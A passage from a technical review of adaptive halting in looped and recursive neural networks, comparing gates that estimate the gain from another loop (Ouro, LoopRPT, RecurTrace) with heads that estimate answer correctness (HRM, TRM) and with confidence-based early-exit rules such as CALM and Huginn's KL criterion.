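The losses enter this formula only as differences between the current loop and later ones, so adding 1 to the loss at every loop would not change the result. Joint training therefore already pushes the gate towards estimating gains, and does not reward it for tracking how good the current answer is in absolute terms. The real gate can only approximate the formula, because it takes a weighted sum of the entries in a single hidden state.

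If later loops bring no gain, every exponential equals 1. With four loops, the ideal gate then outputs 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, which gives each loop an exit probability of 1/4. The cumulative exit probability reaches a threshold of 0.5 after loop 2, so the model stops there. It runs loop 2 even though that loop brings no gain, because a uniform prior does not favor earlier exits.

### How the entropy coefficient shapes the exit distribution

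In *CHASE*, Yu, Matsuo and colleagues (2026) added Ouro's gate to small looped models built from Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token as a transformer does. They pre-trained the models with four loops, attached the gate, and continued training with different values of $\beta$, the coefficient of the entropy term. When $\beta$ was too small, the exit distribution could collapse, and when it was too large, the entropy term overrode the differences between loops. They chose 0.25, aiming for an average entropy of about 1.0 (the maximum for four loops is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$) and an expected exit step of about 3.2.

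The formula for the ideal gate shows both failures. Suppose the expected losses after the four loops are 2.50, 2.30, 2.25 and 2.24.

| β | Exit at loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 | Entropy | Average exit step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 3.73 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.01 | 3.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 1.32 | 2.84 |
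| 1 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.38 | 2.60 |

At the smallest coefficient, an improvement of 0.01 is enough to move every exit to the last loop. At the largest, the gate barely responds to an improvement of 0.26. The gains are the same in every row, so $\beta$ determines how large a gain has to be before the gate responds to it. Average exit steps are therefore not comparable between models trained with different coefficients, just as ACT's stopping times are not comparable under different penalties. Zhu and colleagues lowered the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.05 during pre-training, partly to weaken the pull towards a uniform distribution.

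### Training the gate on measured gains

In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the language model and train only the gate. The model's answers can no longer adapt to where the gate tends to stop, so whatever the gate learns now is about a fixed trajectory. For each token they measure how much a loop lowered the loss, and turn the result into a target between 0 and 1:

$$I_t = \max(0,\; \ell_{t-1} - \ell_t), \qquad w_t = \sigma\big(50\,(I_t - 0.005)\big)$$

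The target $w_t$ is the probability of continuing that the gate should have given, so training pulls $1-\lambda_t$ towards it using the cross-entropy loss

$$-\big[w_t \ln(1-\lambda_t) + (1-w_t)\ln\lambda_t\big]$$

The constant 0.005 acts as the price of a loop, and 50 sets how sharply the target changes around that price.

As printed, the formula gives the gate at loop $t$ the improvement from loop $t-1$ to loop $t$. The gate therefore relies on recent progress, as an animal does when it leaves a feeding place because its intake has fallen. Yu and colleagues, who follow the same method, use the improvement from loop $t$ to loop $t+1$, which better fits Zhu and colleagues' stated aim of weighing the benefit of an extra loop. The two versions disagree when progress is uneven. With losses of 2.0, 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the printed version marks the model as stalled after loop 2, just before its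 only improvement.

Read as a forecast of the next loop, the target takes these values:

| Reduction in loss from the next loop | Target probability of continuing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 |
| 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 |

Zhu and colleagues say a target near 0 means the model should exit, but with their constants the target never falls below 0.44. If a gate learned its targets perfectly, it would give an exit probability of 0.56 at every loop for a token with nothing to gain. The running total would be 0.56, 0.81 and 0.92 over the first three loops, so the model would stop after one loop with a threshold of 0.5 and after three with a threshold of 0.9.

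The target also differs from the expected gain. Cross-entropy training moves the gate's output towards the average target over all the tokens it can't distinguish. Suppose that on one kind of token the next loop lowers the loss by 5 one time in ten and otherwise does nothing. The expected gain is 0.5, and the average target is 0.49. On another kind of token the next loop always lowers the loss by 0.05, and the target is 0.90. Training would make the gate continue more readily on the second kind, although the expected gain there is ten times smaller. The gate's output is closer to the chance of a noticeable improvement than to the expected gain.

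Another problem is that the formula counts only decreases in loss. Say the text is about to report the result of a fair coin toss, and the model's probability for heads drifts randomly from 0.5 to 0.6 during the next loop. The loss falls by 0.18 if the coin landed heads and rises by 0.22 if it landed tails. The loop makes the prediction slightly worse on average, but the average target is 0.72, so the gate learns to continue.

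### Ouro's results on MMLU

Zhu and colleagues tested the gate on MMLU by varying the threshold and recording the accuracy at each average number of loops. At an average of 2.5 loops, the gate reached about 64% after joint training and 66% after the second stage. Running all four loops on every question gave 67.35%. They reported that the second stage improved accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points at most settings.

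With an average of 2.5 loops, the jointly trained gate's 64% is barely better than choosing at random which questions get a third loop. The same model gets 60.4% right with two loops on every question and 66.7% with three, so giving two loops to a random half of the questions and three to the rest should get about 63.6% right with the same average. The gate trained on measured gains beats this random split by more than two points, which is better evidence that Ouro's hidden states carry usable information about how much another loop would help.

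They also tried an untrained rule that stops when the hidden state has moved less than a chosen distance since the previous loop. At two to three loops on average, the rule came within one or two points of the fully trained gate. Other researchers have since compared the gate with simple rules of this kind, and their results were less favourable to the gate.

Yu and colleagues' models give weaker support for the second stage. In their larger model, with 370 million parameters, perplexity was 13.21 at an average of 1.91 loops before the second stage and 13.17 at 1.94 loops after it. The second stage mainly changed how many loops the model ran at a given threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the average fell from 4.00 to 3.18 with no change in perplexity. This reduction is useful, but lowering the threshold on the original gate would have achieved much the same.

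### What the released code does

*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* reports that Ouro's released code computes all the loops for every token. If the user sets an exit threshold, the code then finds the first loop at which the running total reaches it and decodes the hidden state from that loop. The gate therefore chooses among loops that have already run, and saves no computation. Ouro's accuracy figures still show how well the gate chooses, but skipping the loops counted as "saved" would require different code.

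Actually skipping loops is hard because later tokens use what earlier tokens computed. When Yu and colleagues let a standard gate skip loops in their 370-million-parameter model, perplexity rose from 12.2 to as much as 600. A token that left early never updated the running state of the deeper loops, which left gaps in the state that later tokens used. Yu and colleagues then trained the model further on text with such gaps, a method they call CHASE. After this training, the model ran about half its loops, and perplexity stayed within 3 to 4% of its value with all of them running. The smaller model was no faster when it processed one text at a time, but the larger model ran up to 1.8 times as fast with 64 texts at once.

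These results show that the gate's measure of gain is incomplete. Its target covers only the current token's prediction, but a loop can also prepare information that later tokens will need. Graves had suspected that his network used extra steps for this purpose at the ends of words and sentences. The jump to 600 exaggerates how much later tokens depend on the missing loops, because the model had not been trained with loops missing and performed well once it was. Still, a gate trained only on the current token's loss cannot account for that dependence.

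The experiments on Ouro and CHASE do not cover OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so they provide no evidence on whether that model has recurrent depth or a learned halting rule.

### Putting a price on each loop

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopRPT*, bring Ouro closer to Russell and Wefald's rule by charging for time explicitly. They use reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely when they earn a high reward. The reward for exiting at loop $k$ is

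$$R(k) = \big[\log p^{(k)} - \log p_{\text{ref}}\big] - \lambda\,(k - k_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $p^{(k)}$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token after loop $k$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each loop. The reference values come from a slowly updated copy of the model, which has its own stopping step $k_{\text{ref}}$ on the same token. They are the same for every $k$, so they cancel in a comparison of two exits. One more loop raises the reward exactly when it lowers the loss by more than $\lambda$. Unlike Ouro's second-stage target, this reward depends on the size of the gain and also counts increases in loss.

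Tang and colleagues add small random changes to the hidden states so that the model tries different exits, and they train on the tokens where the copy is most uncertain. On the hardest tokens in a set of competition mathematics texts, the larger Ouro model's average number of loops fell from 3.51 to 2.28, while its accuracy rose from 34.4% to 37.2%. But its accuracy with all four loops also rose, from 34.5% to 38.1%. The training changes both the language model and the gate, so part of the earlier stopping must come from better early predictions, and the gate may not have become any better at forecasting gains.

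### Three questions, two of them alike

A model that can take a second loop might face three questions. The first is easy, and the model already gives the right answer a high probability. The second is hard, but one more loop would bring the model most of the way to the right answer. The third asks how a fair coin landed, which another loop would not help the model predict.

| Question | Loss after loop 1 | Loss after loop 2 | Probability of the right answer | Gain |
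|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.90, then 0.90 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.30, then 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50, then 0.50 | 0 |

With any positive penalty per loop, a model that estimates the gain perfectly continues on the hard question and stops at once on the other two. Both decisions to stop are correct, but the signal is identical, so someone who saw only the signal could not tell whether the model knew the answer or was guessing. Stopping early means that more computation would not help, either because the answer is finished or because no amount of computation can settle the question.

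A confidence signal would instead separate the easy question from the other two and, if it controlled the loop, use every available step on the coin. The step penalty in LoopRPT does depend on how uncertain the model is, but it differs only slightly between the easy question and the coin, because Tang and colleagues measure uncertainty as a fraction of the maximum possible over the whole vocabulary. For Ouro's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, a coin flip scores 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

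The decision to continue is more informative about the current answer. Loss can't fall below zero, so if a model can expect to reduce its loss by 0.9, its expected loss must now be at least 0.9. At a loss of 0.9, the model gives the right answer a probability of 41%. An accurate forecast of a large gain therefore implies that the current answer is probably poor. The answer could be good or bad when the forecast is for no gain.

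### A halting head trained on later improvement

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RecurTrace*, provide a real case with the same structure. They take existing Qwen3 language models, freeze them, and make three of the middle layers repeat, with a small added memory of earlier loops. A halting head, which is a single linear layer, reads the average hidden state over the question and outputs the probability that further looping will help. Its training label is

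$$y_t = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \min_{k>t} \ell_k < \ell_t - 0.01, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

where $k$ runs up to 16 loops. The label looks beyond the next loop, so the head can learn to continue through a step that brings no improvement by itself. Like Ouro's target, it can also reward chance, since the lowest of many slightly varying losses will often be a little below the current one.

The main test gave a model with 1.7 billion parameters 2,400 questions from MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, and required it to answer without writing out its reasoning. With a fixed number of loops, accuracy was 50.0% at one loop, peaked at 54.7% at two, and fell to 47.5% at sixteen. With the halting head, accuracy was 56.9% at an average of 2.04 loops, 2.2 points above the best fixed depth for almost the same computation.

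Wang and colleagues required at least two loops, and the head stopped 2,335 of the 2,400 questions there. It gave only about 65 questions more loops, of which 56 changed from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. Choosing questions at random would not have produced this result, because only 151 of the 1,087 questions that the model got wrong at two loops came out right at any depth up to sixteen.

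About 44% of the questions on which the head stopped at two loops had wrong answers. Stopping was still sensible in most of those cases, because no available depth would have produced the right answer. These questions correspond to the coin flips in the example, except that they have answers a better model could find. Of the 65 questions on which the head continued, at least 56 had wrong answers at that point. So here too, continuing was a strong sign that the current answer was wrong, but stopping was only a weak sign that it was right.

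Wang and colleagues also trained the same kind of head to predict whether the current answer was wrong. Accuracy was 55.7% at 2.12 loops, about 30 fewer right answers than with the label based on improvement. They attribute the difference to questions the model gets wrong at every depth, which the label based on wrongness still marks for more computation. A rule that stopped once the model's top answer was far enough ahead of the runner-up used 5.6 loops on average and reached only 54.1%. This is what one would expect if low confidence keeps a model looping on questions it can't solve.

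The head still has limited ability to predict the gain from another loop. After two loops, further looping would have lowered the loss on about 153 questions, and the head identified 55 of them. Its AUC for distinguishing such questions from the rest was 0.74. Without the two-loop minimum, the same threshold stopped most questions after one loop. A lower threshold without the minimum gave an average of 2.80 loops and an accuracy of 53.6%, worse than running two loops every time. Most of the accuracy gain over one loop comes from the fixed minimum, and the head adds its 2.2 points by correctly predicting a small number of extreme cases.

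### Forecasting harm from the first hidden state

More computation can also make an answer worse, a possibility that Ouro's second-stage target leaves out. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter language model in which this effect is large. Each layer mixes in part of its own state from the previous token, and the model can run the whole stack of layers up to four times at each token before producing any output. Aviss trained it with a single pass per token, so it had no opportunity to learn when to stop.

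Aviss tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. With one pass per token, it got 109 right. With four passes on every token, 36 of those became wrong and only 12 of the other 89 became right, which lowered accuracy from 55% to 43%. The average gain from extra passes was negative, but some questions clearly needed them. In a separate run, Aviss started each question at one pass and added passes only while the answer was wrong, which gave 61% accuracy. That figure depends on knowing the right answers, so it is a ceiling for any halting rule that picks one of these four depths for each question.

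To find out whether the model could choose for itself, Aviss trained a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and leaves the model unchanged. The probe uses the state at the first token of the response to predict whether a correct answer will stay correct or become wrong if every later token gets additional passes. Aviss reports that this state already contains the information needed for the prediction, before the model has written any of its reasoning. The probe forecasts the effect of more computation over an entire response, whereas Ouro's gate covers one loop for one token. The hidden state contains evidence about whether more computation will do harm, but without the probe, which was added afterwards, the model has no mechanism that uses this evidence to stop.

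## The view that a halting signal estimates whether the answer is right

A halting signal can also learn to predict whether the network's current answer is correct, which is a simpler question than how much another step would help. After each step, the training procedure compares the current answer with the correct one and trains the signal to predict whether they match. The signal is therefore a confidence estimate by design, though its accuracy depends on the task. The best-known networks of this kind are small and solve puzzles.

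### Halt and continue values

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network (HRM) with 27 million parameters and two recurrent modules. The low-level module updates at every time step, and the high-level module updates only after a short run of low-level steps. After a fixed number of these cycles, the network decodes an answer from the high-level state. This pass is called a segment, and the network can run up to 16 segments, each starting from the state the last one left. Training updates the weights after every segment without tracing errors back into earlier ones, so the network learns to improve whatever state it receives.

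At the end of each segment, a small layer reads the high-level state and outputs a halt value and a continue value, both between 0 and 1. The network learns them by Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward will follow from each possible action. Halting earns a reward of 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. Continuing earns nothing in itself, so its value comes from what the network can earn later. The targets after segment $m$ are

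$$G^m_{\text{halt}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat{y}^m = y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad G^m_{\text{continue}} = \max\big(Q^{m+1}_{\text{halt}},\, Q^{m+1}_{\text{continue}}\big)$$

where $\hat{y}^m$ is the network's answer, $y$ the correct answer, and $Q^{m+1}$ the network's own values one segment later. Suppose the answer after segment 3 is wrong, and after segment 4 the network outputs 0.7 for halting and 0.8 for continuing. The targets for segment 3 are then 0 and 0.8.

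The network halts when the halt value is higher than the continue value. During training, a randomly chosen minimum number of segments sometimes makes it run longer than it otherwise would, which exposes it to the results of continuing.

In HRM, the halt value estimates the chance that the current answer is right, and the continue value estimates the chance of reaching a right answer later. Subtracting the halt value from the continue value gives the gain from continuing, measured in probability of being right instead of reduction in loss. HRM therefore estimates both correctness and the gain from continuing, but neither value includes a penalty for time. If the network has solved a puzzle and its answer will stay the same, accurate halt and continue values would both be 1, and small errors in the estimates would decide when it stops.

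### A single prediction of correctness

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplifies HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with 5 to 7 million parameters. TRM keeps a current answer $y$ and a working state $z$. In each round, it updates $z$ six times using the question, $y$ and $z$ itself, then updates $y$ once using $y$ and $z$. Three rounds make one step, and the model can take up to 16 steps.

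HRM's continue target depends on values from the following segment, so each training update has to run the network twice. TRM drops the continue value and keeps one halting output, $q$. The loss at each step is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(\hat{y}, y) - \big[c \ln \sigma(q) + (1-c)\ln(1-\sigma(q))\big]$$

The first term is the cross-entropy error of the predicted grid. In the second term, $c$ is 1 if every cell of the grid is right and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ turns the output $q$ into a probability. Training moves on to another puzzle when $q$ is above 0, which corresponds to a probability above 0.5.

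As with Ouro's second-stage gate, the output that minimizes average loss is the average target among states the halting head can't distinguish, which here is the share of right answers. If that share is 70%, an output of 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.61, while an output of 0.9 gives 0.76. The head is tiny and takes a weighted sum of 512 numbers from one position in the answer state, much as Ouro's gate does with its hidden state.

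Dropping the continue value did not reduce accuracy. On Sudoku, Jolicoeur-Martineau measured 86.1% with it and 87.4% without it, and did not consider the difference significant. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026), which describes a related model that samples its states at random, also reports that using the halt value alone to decide when to halt worked about as well.

The head's task is demanding because one wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), which applies the idea to graphs, builds the need for every part to be right into the head. Each vertex $v$ gets its own score $q_v$, and the head combines the scores with a smooth minimum, $q = -\ln \sum_v e^{-q_v}$. Scores of 5, 5 and −2 combine to about −2, so a low score at one vertex is enough to keep the model running on the whole graph.

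### Results on Sudoku, mazes and ARC

HRM and TRM were trained on small sets of examples and tested on the same puzzles. Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 training puzzles and about 423,000 test puzzles, and a good conventional solver needs an average of 22 guesses per puzzle. In Maze-Hard, the model has to find the shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze, and that path is more than 110 cells long. In ARC-AGI, the model has to infer a rule from two or three pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed.

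| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary transformer, 27M parameters | HRM, 27M | TRM, 5–7M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 0.0 | 55.0 | 87.4 |
| Maze-Hard | 0.0 | 74.5 | 85.3 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 21.0 | 40.3 | 44.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 7.8 |

The TRM column combines two versions of the model, because the one that does best on Sudoku solves no mazes. The ARC scores also depend on a vote over 1,000 transformed copies of each puzzle. According to *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), this vote adds 10.75 percentage points to TRM's first-attempt score.

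Both models ignored the halting signal during testing and ran all 16 steps on every puzzle. These scores therefore measure what the networks can do after training that involved halting, not how well the signal works.

### What halting contributes

During training, the halting output determines how long the network works on one puzzle before moving to another. On Sudoku-Extreme, HRM used fewer than two segments per puzzle on average, so it trained on far more puzzles in the same time than it would have with 16 segments each. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that TRM generalised significantly worse without halting, probably because it spent too long on the same examples. Halting helps here by making the training data more varied, and a fairly crude rule for when to move to the next puzzle might provide much of the same benefit.

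*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an analysis by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found that learned halting improved HRM's accuracy by only a few points over a fixed 16 segments. ARC Prize first tested HRM on hidden tasks, where the model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, and then retrained it with parts changed. Allowing two segments instead of one raised accuracy by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled it. Training with many segments also raised the accuracy of the first answer by more than 15 points, so much of the benefit of repetition came from training and did not depend on when the model halted at test time.

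ARC Prize left open whether halting at test time could improve answers as well as save computation. ARC is poorly suited to testing this, since *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* found that TRM reaches most of its final accuracy at the first step. The choice of when to stop matters more on Sudoku. In a separate experiment with a much larger training set, Wang, Li and colleagues found that HRM with halting used far fewer segments than a version that always ran the maximum number, and was about as accurate.

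*A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) also found that halting early improved accuracy, in HRM and TRM networks with weights compressed to low precision. Using the halting head to decide when to stop scored 1.23 points higher than running all 16 steps, and took 8.15 steps on average, because it kept correct answers that later steps would have made wrong. A rule based only on convergence stopped sooner, at 6.04 steps, but scored 0.36 points below the full run.

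### Choosing among several attempts

If a halting head estimates correctness, its score should make it possible to pick the right answer from several attempts at the same puzzle. This is a sharper test than comparing different puzzles, where a signal could predict success just by tracking difficulty, since easy puzzles tend to finish early and come out right. A signal that measured only difficulty would give every attempt at the same puzzle the same score, so it could not distinguish them. A gain signal would not help much either, because it is close to zero for any settled attempt, right or wrong.

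Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, ran this test on TRM networks without retraining them. They added random noise to the state at every step, so repeated attempts at a puzzle took different paths, and kept the answer with the highest halting output. Corbett, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning*, did much the same with 16 attempts per puzzle. The table compares this selection method with a majority vote and a perfect selector, which succeeds whenever at least one attempt is right.

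| Accuracy (%) | One ordinary run | Most common answer | Highest halting output | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme, 16 attempts (Corbett and colleagues) | 85.9 | 96.8 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| Five kinds of logic puzzle, 100 attempts (Sghaier and colleagues) | 81.2 | 86.2 | 94.6 | 96.0 |
| Queens on a 10 × 10 board, 20 attempts (Sghaier and colleagues) | 82.4 | 80.9 | 94.9 | 95.2 |
| Queens on a 16 × 16 board, 20 attempts (Sghaier and colleagues) | 48.1 | 43.1 | 75.5 | 82.1 |
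| Maze-Hard, any shortest path, 100 attempts (Sghaier and colleagues) | 90.8 | 93.2 | 91.3 | 98.0 |

Corbett and colleagues found that the halting head separates right from wrong Sudoku attempts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 1. They also examined 1,427 puzzles that the ordinary run gets wrong. For 88.4% of these, at least one noisy attempt was correct. Picking the attempt with the highest halting output also solved 88.4%, compared with 79.5% for the vote.

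Results on the queens puzzles show that the head does more than detect the network's most common answer. The task is to complete a board so that no two queens attack each other, and most of the test boards have several solutions. Correct runs are spread across these solutions, while many failed runs end on the same board, often the original with no queens added. Voting for the most common answer therefore does worse than a single run. The head gives the unfilled boards scores near zero and usually finds a valid solution among the rest, even though the network was trained only on boards with a single solution.

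The time at which a network halts can also indicate whether its answer is right. Dillon (2026), in *Speed is Confidence*, combined three TRM networks with four rotations of each Sudoku and used the answer from the first of the twelve runs to halt. This gave 97.2% accuracy, compared with 91.5% for averaging the predictions of all twelve, and took about a tenth of the steps. When at least one run halted at the first opportunity, the answer was right 99.2% of the time, but accuracy fell to 78% on puzzles that needed eight or more steps. That drop could simply mean that the slower puzzles were harder. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the success of the first run to halt, since all twelve runs work on the same puzzle.

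Taking the first confident answer becomes riskier as the number of attempts grows. Sghaier and colleagues tried stopping as soon as any attempt reached a probability of 0.9. With one attempt at a time, accuracy was 94.9% at about a twentieth of the usual computation. With 50 attempts in parallel, accuracy fell to 92.3%, because a larger group is more likely to include an attempt that is confident early but wrong.

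### Why mazes are harder to judge

On Maze-Hard, choosing among attempts by their halting output barely improves on one ordinary run and does worse than voting, even though some of the attempts are right. Corbett and colleagues trace this to the training of the halting head, whose loss fell almost to zero on Sudoku but stayed high and unstable on mazes. They suggest that mazes are hard to judge because a path can reach the goal and still be wrong if a shorter one exists.

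The labels are probably another reason. A maze can have several shortest paths, but the dataset stores only one, and training marks the others as wrong. A network can't determine from its own state which of two equally short paths the dataset contains. When Sghaier and colleagues accepted any shortest path, the gap between the head's choices and a perfect judge's shrank from 11.2 to 6.7 points. The remaining gap is a failure of the head itself, and it is large compared with the gap on Sudoku.

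Corbett and colleagues also explain why the training loss can't rule this out. They prove that a head with accurate probabilities will score right attempts higher than wrong ones. However, a trained head might not reach that optimum. The optimum also concerns the average over training puzzles, whereas choosing an answer means comparing several attempts at one new puzzle.

### The case for self-assessment

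Of the designs covered so far, these come closest to checking one's own work in the ordinary sense. The halting head is trained to predict whether the network's own answer is right. The same Sudoku is labeled 0 while the network is getting it wrong and 1 once it gets it right, so the head can't learn the label from the puzzle alone. The head takes the network's own state as input, and its output determines whether the network continues, at least during training and in the later experiments that also use it at test time.

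The head's behaviour on wrong answers supports this reading. Dillon found that failed Sudokus typically had 78 to 80 of the 81 cells right, yet the halting probability stayed below 0.5 throughout. A signal that tracked progress or convergence might well have triggered a halt on grids so nearly complete. Across 100 logic puzzles, Sghaier and colleagues found that the head's final output averaged about +6 on right answers and −6 on wrong ones, equivalent to probabilities of 0.998 and 0.002.

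One objection is that the head may just be checking the grid for errors. A wrong Sudoku solution usually contains a repeated digit, which a program could detect without any knowledge of the network. TRM's design gives this objection some support, because the head reads the answer state $y$ and not the working state $z$, and Jolicoeur-Martineau describes $y$ as simply the current solution in encoded form. If the head has learned what bad grids look like, its signal is more like an external check of the answer than an expression of the network's own uncertainty.

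A result from Sghaier and colleagues counts against the simplest version of this objection. They drew several grids at random from the output probabilities of a single state, and the halting head gave them all the same score because its input is the state, not the grid drawn from it. An outside checker would have distinguished the right grids from the wrong ones. So the head assesses the state that produces the answer, even if the features it relies on are mostly features of the answer. A more direct test would put another solver's grid into the network's answer state. If the head had learned to grade grids, it should score that grid as accurately as the network's own.

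There is better evidence that the features are superficial. With moderate noise on Sudoku-Extreme, the head chose a right answer for 98.5% of puzzles. This fell to 80.0% at the highest noise level that Sghaier and colleagues tested. Nearly every puzzle still had a right answer among its attempts, and majority-vote accuracy fell by no more than four points, so the head must have been giving its highest scores to wrong answers. It had learned to judge states from ordinary runs, and strong noise pushed the network into unfamiliar ones. Human confidence can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, so this result doesn't settle whether the signal is self-assessment, but it does limit how much the signal should be trusted outside training conditions.

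Sghaier and colleagues report another negative result that supports the same conclusion. They tried to steer the network towards right answers by nudging its state in whatever direction raised the halting output. The nudges gave no benefit beyond that of random noise, so raising the network's confidence did not in itself make it right more often.

The other main objection is that puzzles are a favourable setting. Training needs a definite right answer to compare with after every step, and Sudoku provides one that is also easy to check. Selection helped less on ARC-AGI-2, where it raised first-attempt accuracy only from 7.4% to 8.5%, and Sghaier and colleagues suspect this is because the answers are harder to verify. An ARC grid can look tidy and still follow the wrong rule. Essays, plans and most conversations are harder still to check, and it isn't clear what the head's target would be for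 them.

### A puzzle the model will never solve

HRM and TRM show how estimating gain and estimating correctness can lead to opposite decisions on a puzzle the network cannot solve. Suppose HRM accurately estimates the value of halting as 0.02, because its current answer is almost certainly wrong, and the value of continuing as 0.02 too, because later answers will be no better. The gain from continuing is zero, so with even a tiny penalty for time the network should stop at once. TRM estimates only the value of halting. Its halting probability of 0.02 is far below 0.5, so it continues to the last of its 16 steps and finishes with the same wrong answer.

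In Dillon's record of TRM's training, the network early on solved 10% of puzzles and took 15.0 steps on average. Later it solved 85% and averaged 4.4 steps. If the unsolved 15% all ran to the limit of 16 steps, they used more than half of the total computation at that stage.

The correctness signal also doesn't distinguish a hopeless puzzle from one that the network is about to solve. Sghaier and colleagues describe runs in which the network circles around a wrong answer for many steps and then suddenly jumps to the right one. Until the jump, the halting output is negative, just as it is in runs that never succeed, because the head was trained only to detect whether the current answer is right. The output therefore doesn't show which runs would benefit greatly from continuing and which wouldn't benefit at all.

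Unlike a gain signal, low confidence at the end of a run indicates that the answer is probably wrong, which can be a reason to start again. Dillon took the Sudoku puzzles that an ordinary TRM had failed and relabelled the digits of each in eight ways, which doesn't change the logic. The network solved 89% of the puzzles in at least one version. Many of the failures therefore depended on where the network had started. Sghaier and colleagues found that a single attempt of 1,600 steps solved 83.4% of their logic puzzles, while 100 attempts of 16 steps, with the halting head choosing the answer, solved 94.6% using the same amount of computation.

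## The view that the gate adds little to ordinary confidence

Ouro's gate and its output layer use the same hidden state, and checking whether the output layer's prediction is confident or has stopped changing requires no further training. On the deflationary view, such signals already show when to stop, and a trained gate mostly repeats them. Popescu and colleagues, who make the fullest case for this view, call adaptive depth "a trajectory–readout problem, not a gate-learning problem".

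### Stopping when the prediction is confident

The simplest readouts use the prediction at a single step. If $p_t(k)$ is the probability of answer $k$ after step $t$, and $p_{t,(1)}$ and $p_{t,(2)}$ are the two highest probabilities, the usual measures are the top-1 probability, the margin and the entropy:

$$C_t = \max_k p_t(k), \qquad M_t = p_{t,(1)} - p_{t,(2)}, \qquad H_t = -\sum_k p_t(k)\ln p_t(k)$$

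A rule stops the network when $C_t$ or $M_t$ rises above a threshold, or when $H_t$ falls below one. Popescu and colleagues calculate the margin from the raw scores that the output layer produces before converting them to probabilities.

Researchers used such rules on ordinary networks well before the current looped language models. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) let a language model with eight decoder layers output each token from an earlier layer when confidence was high enough. Their method, CALM, can measure confidence by the margin, by the similarity between the hidden states of successive layers, or with a small trained classifier. The classifier has the same form as Ouro's gate. They trained it, with the rest of the model frozen, to predict whether the current layer's top token matches the last layer's.

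They set the thresholds so that the text stayed within a chosen distance of the full model's output. At the strictest tolerance they report for this distance, the model used these average numbers of layers per token:

| Task | Margin | Trained classifier | Hidden-state similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 5.73 | 7.16 | 8.00 |
| Translating into French | 3.35 | 5.50 | 7.68 |
| Answering questions | 1.65 | 2.59 | 2.00 |

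The margin needed the fewest layers on every task, although it was not trained to decide when to stop. But it requires the output layer to score the whole vocabulary after every layer, which takes a lot of computation. On summarisation, the classifier ran the model 1.42 times as fast as normal and the margin 1.41 times, even though the margin used fewer layers. A trained gate can therefore be a useful substitute for confidence because it takes less computation, even if it contains no additional information.

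None of the three signals came close to the best possible stopping rule. Schuster and colleagues also tested an oracle that stopped at the first layer whose top token matched the last layer's. On summarisation, the oracle needed only about 1.5 layers per token, with almost no loss of quality. The predictions therefore settled much earlier than any of the signals indicated.

### Stopping when the prediction settles

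Other readouts compare successive steps. Huginn's developers, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between one prediction and the next:

$$D_t = \sum_k p_t(k)\ln\frac{p_t(k)}{p_{t-1}(k)}$$

Huginn stops working on a token when the KL divergence between its output distributions at two successive steps falls below 0.0005. The model was never trained to stop early, but the rule barely changed its score on a conversation benchmark, which was 5.56 with early exits and 5.63 without. It took 3.5 more steps on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics.

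A similar rule uses the distance between successive hidden states, $\lVert h_t - h_{t-1}\rVert$, or the cosine of the angle between them. This avoids decoding a prediction at each step, but the hidden state may keep changing after the prediction has settled. On some tokens, Huginn's hidden state follows a regular orbit, so if the model halted only when the state stopped moving, it could run for the maximum number of steps.

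Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT Loses Patience*, used only the top answer and counted how many times in a row it had stayed the same:

$$n_t = \begin{cases} n_{t-1}+1 & \text{if the top answer is the same as at step } t-1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

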